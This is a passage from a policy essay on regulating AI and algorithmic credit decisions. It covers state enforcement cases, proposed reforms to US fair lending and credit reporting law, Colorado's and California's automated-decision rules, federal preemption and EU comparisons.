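States can enforce their own laws against discrimination, which the 2026 rewrite of Regulation B did not change. Venable reports that many large states allow claims based on a practice's effects. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 under a civil rights law that covers lending.

Protection varies a lot between states, and it can be hard to tell how much a law covers. Venable cites California's Unruh Act as a law that lets private plaintiffs bring effects-based claims. But the California Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) that plaintiffs suing under the act generally have to prove intentional discrimination. A Californian refused a car-repair loan may therefore have less protection than Venable's example suggests. National lenders have to allow for the strictest states' laws, but a lender has more freedom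 if it stays out of those states.

Massachusetts has taken the strongest enforcement action over a lending model. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, an online student lender. Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this input disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and allegedly gave some people inaccurate reasons for a refusal.

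Earnest agreed to test its models and set up a system for overseeing them. The case settled, so no court decided whether using the default rate was illegal. Still, the case shows how much an official with the power to demand a lender's records can find out.

New York's inquiry into the Apple Card had the opposite result. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. The state's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs Bank, which issued the card, and analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

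In its March 2021 report, the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, whether intentional or through disparate impact. It explained that spouses who share finances can have very different credit histories, for example if one is only an authorized user on the other's card. But it criticized the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had made it hard for customers to understand their credit limits.

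The complaints were reasonable given what the couples could see, but only the bank's full records could show whether the gaps were part of a wider pattern. The inquiry therefore checked how the bank treated women and also protected the bank from an unproven accusation. New York could examine those records because Goldman Sachs Bank has a state charter. If a national bank had issued the card, New York could have sued it under the state's fair lending law, but only federal regulators could have examined it.

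## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

Massachusetts and New York both examined lending models under laws not written for algorithms. People who oppose changing the FCRA and ECOA similarly argue that the federal acts can already be applied to algorithmic lending.

### The case for existing law

ECOA already requires Denise's lender to give reasons, whatever model it uses and wherever its data came from. A statute about AI would have to define AI, and a lender could avoid it by using a simpler program that did the same harm. According to the National Law Review, Rodney Hood, then the acting Comptroller of the Currency, likewise thought in April 2025 that the risk-based, technology-neutral principles behind the rest of bank supervision should also govern AI.

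Supporters of this view also worry about people with little credit history. About 32 million American adults have no credit score. In Reg Report's *Acting OCC leader sees AI as powerful* (2025), Hood is quoted as expecting rent payment and cash flow data to improve credit models and "increase financial inclusion". The NCRC Innovation Council's *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the Executive Order on AI*, which Upstart hosts on its website, also links newer models to wider access and asks regulators to clarify fair lending tests. Some landlords would stop sharing rent records if they had to run a dispute department to do so.

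Reformers accept much of this. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told House Democrats in August that consumer protection law "plainly applies" whether or not a company uses AI. Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) concluded that existing law and powers "go a long way, if regulators want to use them". That condition matters because the CFPB and the FTC have stopped looking for much of what they used to look for.

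Better Markets also cites a winter 2025 CFPB report in which examiners found that AI scoring models produced refusals lenders couldn't explain as the law requires. Either side could use this example, since the examiners found the problem without a new statute, but the duty to give reasons, which dates from the 1970s, hadn't prevented it.

The argument works better for ECOA than for the FCRA, which applies regardless of the technology used but depends on how data reaches the lender. In an example from PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing her rental history, and her rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. The worry about losing useful data also looks overstated for bank transactions, since Nova Credit and Plaid Check already accept the FCRA's duties and lenders have kept adopting bank data.

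### Widening the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Angel Lin of the Greenlining Institute, a racial and economic justice group, supports treating data brokers involved in lending as consumer reporting agencies. The CFPB's withdrawn proposal would often have done this. If Congress did it by statute, Denise could see her social media data and dispute a mix-up, even if the data had passed through three companies with disclaimers in their contracts. A court also couldn't reject the change on the ground that the CFPB had misread the act.

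Data sellers would bear most of the cost. Many would have to split their databases or choose between selling to lenders and selling to advertisers. Investigators would need a permitted purpose for searches they now run freely. Some brokers would probably stop selling to lenders. Losing social media data would be no great loss, but losing rent records could be.

A broader definition of a data seller wouldn't cover the lender's own website log. Congress could make lenders treat their own records as consumer reports, but every store that offers a credit card would then need a reinvestigation system for its server logs. It would be cheaper to extend section 1681m(b), which now entitles Denise to the "nature of the information" from some outside sources. Congress could apply it to the lender's own records and give borrowers the right to get a copy and have errors corrected. Denise would then see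 that the lender's clock had recorded her application three hours late, and she could have the time corrected.

The lender already holds this data, so its main expense would be answering requests. Lenders could fairly object that fraudsters would use a full list of device signals to learn what to fake. Congress would probably need an exception for fraud checks, and some lenders would be tempted to claim it for data they use for other purposes.

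Better notices also need enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the Federal Reserve listed failures in FCRA adverse action notices among the top consumer compliance violations in 2022. Letting consumers sue over these notices again would help people like Terry Fischl without changing any definition. It would also lead to more lawsuits, including some over trivial defects in forms.

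Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo proposed a more thorough redesign in *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data* (2016). Their model statute, the Fairness and Transparency in Credit Scoring Act, would cover credit scoring tools and the data they use, whether or not a consumer reporting agency supplied it. People could inspect and challenge that data, and scoring companies would bear more of the burden of showing that their tools are accurate and don't rely on proxies for sensitive characteristics.

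This would remove the odd differences between Denise's four sources. The rule on proxies is the hard part, because a strict version would ban some of the best predictors of repayment, such as income, while a loose one would let companies decide which correlations are acceptable. Small scoring companies would also struggle to pay for the proof. Congress has not adopted the model statute.

### Limits on kinds of data

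Some applicants object to lenders using certain data at all, and better access to that data doesn't help them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems* proposes a federal certification for responsible lenders, with guidelines on which inputs they may use. Lenders could not consider which college an applicant attended unless an oversight body approved an exception as a business necessity. Certified lenders could get grants, government contracts or tax credits.

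The proposal says certain newer inputs, including social media activity, shopping habits and bank account balances, "have no place" in judging creditworthiness. This groups bank balances, which are some of the best-supported non-traditional data, with some of the worst. If the law removed only the social media score from Denise's application and left the rest of the model unchanged, she would get the loan, but removing only the bank data would raise her estimated risk from 14.2% to 18.2%.

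A narrow ban on social media data would have little effect on US lenders, since few seem to use it. A ban on device data might make lenders' predictions less accurate, since adding these data to the bureau score improved predictions in the German retail study. Neither ban would prevent other inputs from serving as substitutes for the banned data.

The National Consumer Law Center would instead require regular checks that AI models are fair, replicable, and "empirically derived and statistically sound". Regulation B already has a test in those words, but applies it only to scoring systems that use age. Extending the test to every model would keep out a poorly validated social media score without banning any category of data. It would not keep out an accurate predictor that many people find offensive, such as payments to a marriage counselor.

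### Guaranteed explanations and independent audits

In a November 2026 report, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. The group had set out the details in its August submission.

ECOA already guarantees an explanation of most refusals. The main change would be that lenders would have to show that a system can produce specific and accurate reasons before using it on applicants. Lenders can now start using a model without testing its explanation method, and a problem may go unnoticed unless an examiner or a refused applicant finds it. The new duty would roughly restore the CFPB's withdrawn expectation that lenders validate their explanations.

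Consumers' Checkbook's *AI and Algorithms Increasingly Control Our Financial Fates* describes a stricter explanation requirement proposed by Consumer Reports. A lender would have to explain its decision clearly enough for the applicant to tell whether it relied on inaccurate information, and include steps she could take to improve her chances. Companies could not use a tool too complex to meet this standard.

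FinRegLab's results give a rough upper limit on how many approvals that prohibition would eliminate. If every lender had to switch from machine learning back to logistic regression, about 25 in every 1,000 applicants would lose their approval at a 3% cut-off. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because explainable boosting machines are nearly as accurate as XGBoost.

A guarantee of accuracy also wouldn't determine which reasons a lender should give. Marcus's lender could show in advance that its scorecard produces accurate reasons and still choose the comparison that leaves out his social score. Regulators could fix this at little expense by requiring lenders to compare refused applicants with people who narrowly passed, and to describe that group. But they would have to accept that a standard comparison will work poorly for some models.

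Independent audits would check how a model treats different groups. Better Markets wants lenders to test models before and during use, and to keep the inputs and model versions needed to reconstruct any decision. It also wants lenders to be required to search for less discriminatory models and adopt one if the improvement is material.

The duty to adopt a better model matters because an audit alone may change nothing. Better Markets reports that Relman Colfax, as Upstart's monitor, found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval rates for Black applicants, and that Upstart declined to adopt an available alternative. But a lender that adopted a model to help one group could now face a claim under Regulation B's new comment on intent. Congress or the CFPB would have to resolve that conflict before imposing the duty.

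Audits would cost small lenders the most per loan. A hypothetical $100,000 audit would add $5 to the cost of each loan for a lender that makes 20,000 loans a year and $200 for one that makes 500. An auditor could test a vendor's model once for all the lenders that use it, but the results might not hold for each lender's applicants. Auditors who depend on lenders for their fees may also hesitate to report problems.

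The Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies supplying lending software should have to show their models to a bank's examiner on request. This would be cheaper than a private audit and would avoid the problem of who pays. It would work only if the lender has an examiner, and if that examiner has the time and instructions to review the models.

### A right to human review

Denise applied at night because she works evenings, but current law doesn't require anyone to listen to that explanation. A right to human review would let her explain this to someone who could change the result.

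Suppose a review takes an employee 45 minutes and costs the lender $30. That is about equal to the revenue from the $500 loan in the Federal Reserve's example, so automatic reviews could make very small loans unprofitable. Denise's $5,000 loan at 22% over three years would bring in roughly $1,870 in interest, and the review would cost less than 2% of that. Congress could limit the right to a review to larger loans, although people who borrow $500 may have the fewest alternatives.

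The quality of human review is harder to control than its cost. An employee who sees a 14.2% estimated default risk beside a 12% cut-off may simply confirm the refusal. One with wide discretion may favor applicants who write well or seem familiar, which would bring back some of the bias that ECOA was meant to remove. The lender could reduce both risks by recording why reviewers change decisions and comparing the results across groups, but Regulation B's ban on asking about race makes that comparison difficult.

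### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado will soon test several of these ideas. Its 2024 AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to June 30 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On April 27, a federal court blocked enforcement with a temporary restraining order (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Lawmakers passed a replacement on May 12 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed it two days later.

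Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, including those about lending. It covers any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. If Denise lived in Colorado and applied that January, she would get several things that federal law doesn't give her.

The lender would have to tell her within 30 days what part the system played in the refusal, and how to request more information. On request, it would have to disclose the system's name and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer gives it the necessary information. So she should learn about the social media data whether or not the company that sold it is a consumer reporting agency. The lender could withhold trade secrets but would have to tell her it was doing so.

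She could also ask for instructions on correcting false data, and for a review by a trained person with authority to override the decision. That person must consider the primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. The lender has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it could make a serious argument that a $30 review is too expensive.

The statute does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Denise could correct the time in the log but not the model's inference from it. The right to correct data also depends on Colorado's general privacy law, which exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy law. For correction requests, the new act removes three of that law's exceptions, but apparently not the exemption for financial institutions. A lender might therefore argue that it doesn't have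 to correct its records at all.

Samayoa (2026), in *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it*, objects that describing AI's role does not explain its reasoning. This is a fair criticism of the new act in general, but it matters less for loans because ECOA separately requires reasons. The loss of the 2024 law's duties on discrimination matters more. Among the duties lawmakers removed were reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and annual impact assessments, according to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*. The state's older anti-discrimination law still applies, but someone has to detect the discrimination before the law can be used against it.

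The rewritten act also drops the 2024 law's exemption for banks, which let a bank claim full compliance if its regulators applied equivalent standards. It has no general exemption for data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal financial privacy law, though it doesn't require disclosures that would violate that law.

Under Colorado's statute, a federal notice counts only if it also satisfies the state's own disclosure requirements. A letter giving Denise four reasons and a bureau's address would not be enough by itself. The lender could add a short paragraph about the system and her Colorado rights to that letter instead of sending a second one. Cooley describes the rule more loosely, treating a lender that sends the federal notices as complying.

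Many details depend on rules that Colorado's attorney general must adopt by January 1. The attorney general's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26. Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft sets detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and for what counts as meaningful human review. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the draft would create more work for companies than the statutes suggest.

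Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The act covers housing, jobs, insurance and education as well as loans, so Denise is unlikely to get much individual attention.

### California's exemptions

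California's privacy agency has issued similar rules on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act, but they cover far less lending.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Systems covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that replace or substantially replace human decision-making |
| Role for a person | Review after a refusal, where commercially reasonable | A right to opt out of the automated decision, unless the business offers an appeal to a person or another exception applies |
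| Data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | No general exemption | Exempt |
| Activity that the FCRA regulates | No general exemption | Exempt |
| Private lawsuits under these rules | No | No |

California's rules exempt data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what Denise's lender knows about her. The federal rules protect people who apply for a personal loan, even if the lender refuses them, and treat information a lender collects through a web cookie as financial information. Her device data would therefore probably fall outside California's rules, even though neither the FCRA nor the federal privacy law lets her correct it.

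According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), Colorado's rules are likely to influence AI policy more widely because they cover data that California exempts. A national lender might find it easier to send every applicant the Colorado letter than to maintain separate versions.

California offers more help against data brokers. Lin points to its broker registry and people's right to have brokers delete their data. These deletion rules also exempt activity that the FCRA covers. If the company that scored Denise is a consumer reporting agency, she can dispute its data but can't use the state's system to delete it. Otherwise, she may be able to have the data deleted, but she has no federal right to dispute it.

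### How far federal law displaces state law

States can fill only the gaps that federal law leaves open to them. ECOA preserves state laws that protect applicants better. The FCRA generally preserves state laws on consumer information unless they conflict with the act, but section 1681t lists subjects on which states may impose no requirements. One of them is the duties of a person who takes adverse action, as regulated by the FCRA's provisions on refusal notices.

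In 2022 the CFPB interpreted this list to mean that the FCRA overrides only a narrow set of state laws. It withdrew that interpretation in May 2025 and replaced it in October 2025 with the view that the act generally overrides state laws that touch on broad areas of credit reporting.

Under the broader reading, a lender could argue that Colorado may not require any extra notice after a refusal based on a credit report. Colorado could answer that its notice describes the automated system, a subject the FCRA doesn't mention. Colorado's right to human review looks safer, because the FCRA's notice provisions don't cover reconsidering an application.

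The October interpretation is guidance, so courts don't have to follow it. In *Consumer Data Industry Association v. Frey* (2022), the federal appeals court in Boston rejected a broad reading of the list in a case about Maine's limits on reporting medical debt and debts caused by economic abuse. Other courts may disagree, and lenders have to decide what to put in their letters before all of them have ruled.

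If Congress extended the FCRA to more data sellers, it could also prevent states from regulating some of what those sellers do. Unless the bill explicitly preserved stronger state laws, borrowers in the most protective states could end up with less protection than they have now.

The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December the president signed an executive order in which he criticized Colorado's 2024 law and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an override still needs Congress or a judge.

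Lenders reasonably complain about the cost of complying with fifty different laws. But the National Consumer Law Center urged Congress in August 2026 to reject any override of state consumer protections, and Better Markets wants any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". A single national standard would be easier to defend if it gave borrowers something in exchange for the state protections they would lose.

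### The European comparison

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When a lender relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, the applicant can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid these duties by arguing that the lender made the final choice. If Denise lived in Germany, she might have rights against the company that calculated her social media score as well as against the lender.

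In a second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the Court's February 2025 ruling against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but the company did not have to explain every step of the calculation.

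Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, doubts that technical explanations help consumers much and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". He thinks lenders should have to describe how the model produced a refusal and also justify the refusal by legal and social standards. In Denise's case, the lender would have to defend its use of her typing errors, which neither US act requires.

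The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, comes closer to that. It limits credit assessments to relevant, accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, and it does not allow social networks as an outside source. Applicants assessed by automated means can ask for an explanation and a human review. The directive does not clearly settle whether device data counts as information about someone's "economic circumstances", but it would make Denise's social media score illegal.

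The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, and that those for credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, eleven months after Colorado's law takes effect.
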